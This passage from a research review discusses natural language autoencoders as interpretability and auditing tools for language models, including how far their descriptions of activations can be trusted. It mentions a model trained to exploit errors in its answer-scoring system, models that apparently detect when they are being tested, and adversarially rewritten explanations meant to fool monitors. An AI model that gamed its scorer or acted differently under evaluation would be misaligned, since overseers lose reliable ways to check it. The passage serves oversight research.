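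The descriptions can also help find the causes of a model's odd behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's text mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In a separate test, AI agents had to work out why a model had odd habits, when the cause was that it had been trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could find this cause without access to the training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help. The SAE evidence included a latent for one of the habits, chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

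Researchers can also edit the description and observe how the model's output changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the model switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house". The activation therefore affects the rhyme, but the modest success rate means that the description captures the plan imperfectly or that the plan is partly stored elsewhere.

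### Why good reconstruction does not make the text true

The descriptions also contain many false statements, such as references to sentences that are not in the prompt and to historical sources that the text never cites. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

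Šekrst and Geld explain that training doesn't remove the false claims because the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation. Suppose a description reads "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". If the first half is enough to identify the activation, the second half can be true, false or missing without affecting the score. When a false clause does change the reconstruction, the score depends on how the reconstruction changes, not on whether the clause is true.

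Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the truth of a claim slightly affects reconstruction. Deleting a true claim about the input text worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. The effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims, and deleting false claims related to the topic did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that we would expect this pattern if the reconstructor responds to closeness in topic, because true claims about a text tend to be the closest.

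*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For one activation from each of 40 conversations, it treated the NLA's description as the true account and compared it with eight competing accounts. The reconstructor turned each account into an activation, and the test selected the account whose activation was closest to the real one.

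The true account won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. Against fluent copies of itself with one, two or four claims falsified, it won only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With a single false claim, it won 60%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%.

One false account differed from the original only in replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The next table shows how much further the reconstruction moves, on average, from the real activation after each kind of change.

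| Change to the account | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| One false claim | 0.06 degrees |
| Light paraphrase that keeps every claim true | 1.78 degrees |
| Account of another conversation | 23.86 degrees |

A true account in new words therefore scores worse than a false one that keeps nearly the same wording. Changing one token barely increases the error, because the reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees and the change moves it by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. If the angle were exactly 90 degrees, the new error would be about $\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$ degrees, a rise of 0.06.

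The test favours the NLA in one respect, because the reconstructor receives the real activation and a human reader would not. But it treats the NLA's own description as true, though the details are often wrong. It also covers only one NLA and a few dozen conversations. All the false claims are about the content of the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it. The test doesn't cover claims about what the model intends, which auditors most need to check.

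Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one such claim, that a model suspects it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA's text suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model's output never mentioned it. The NLA's text suggested it less often in real use, and usually less often when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only recorded how artificial the prompt looked would change in the same way. The experiments show that the NLA's text reflects some difference between tests and real use, but they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

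### Claims that can be checked

The activation may also not contain the detail, in which case no reader could recover it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports signs of this in a released NLA for a Qwen-2.5-7B model. Changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The share of these details that the activation contains is probably higher, since the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. A separate linear probe, a simple model trained to read information from activations, was also about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general topic.

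Dingeto found the private codes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for, in small synthetic models where he knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some wording that was false. A separately trained reconstructor didn't respond to that wording, so the code was specific to the original pair. Denamganaï found little sign of a private vocabulary in the NLA he tested, so it is unclear how often such codes arise at larger scales.

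Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the language model instead of the NLA. Developers choose facts that they want to be able to check, and train the model with an extra term in its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}.$$

The second part is low when a simple linear layer can read the chosen facts from the activation. In the synthetic models, new NLAs then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the NLA still got fewer than half of the chosen facts right, up from almost none. RECAP more clearly improved the checking of claims. A new probe separated the NLA's true claims about these facts from its false ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. When an adversary rewrote explanations to include false claims but kept the reconstruction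 score high, the probe still scored 0.95, while the probe for the ordinary model fell to 0.51.

As in the pathway networks of the previous section, RECAP's designers decide in advance what part of the network should represent, so neither method can help with a fact that nobody thought to include. RECAP also requires training the language model itself, which an outside auditor usually can't do.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, leave the language model unchanged and test NLAs on tasks closer to real audits. One task concerns information that a model represents but can't report well, such as the native language of an essay's author. Qwen3-8B usually answered such questions more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the essay itself. This is strong evidence that NLA text can reveal information that the model's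 own answers don't. Another task tests whether NLA text shows that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. The researchers can check whether the hint was the cause by removing it and running the model again.

The researchers improved the NLA by giving it activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a summary of earlier tokens. They then trained it briefly with an extra reward from a language model that judged whether the NLA's claims about the text were true. This made the claims substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activation. Using the same reward throughout training worked less well because the descriptions became vague.

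Training longer on reconstruction alone did not reliably improve performance on these tasks. Performance on every task improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLA got worse at identifying when a book was written and at naming the method behind a mathematical answer, even though its reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the NLA replaced details of little use for reconstruction with others that raised its score. After the early steps, its detection of misleading hints barely changed with either more training or a better design, perhaps because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.
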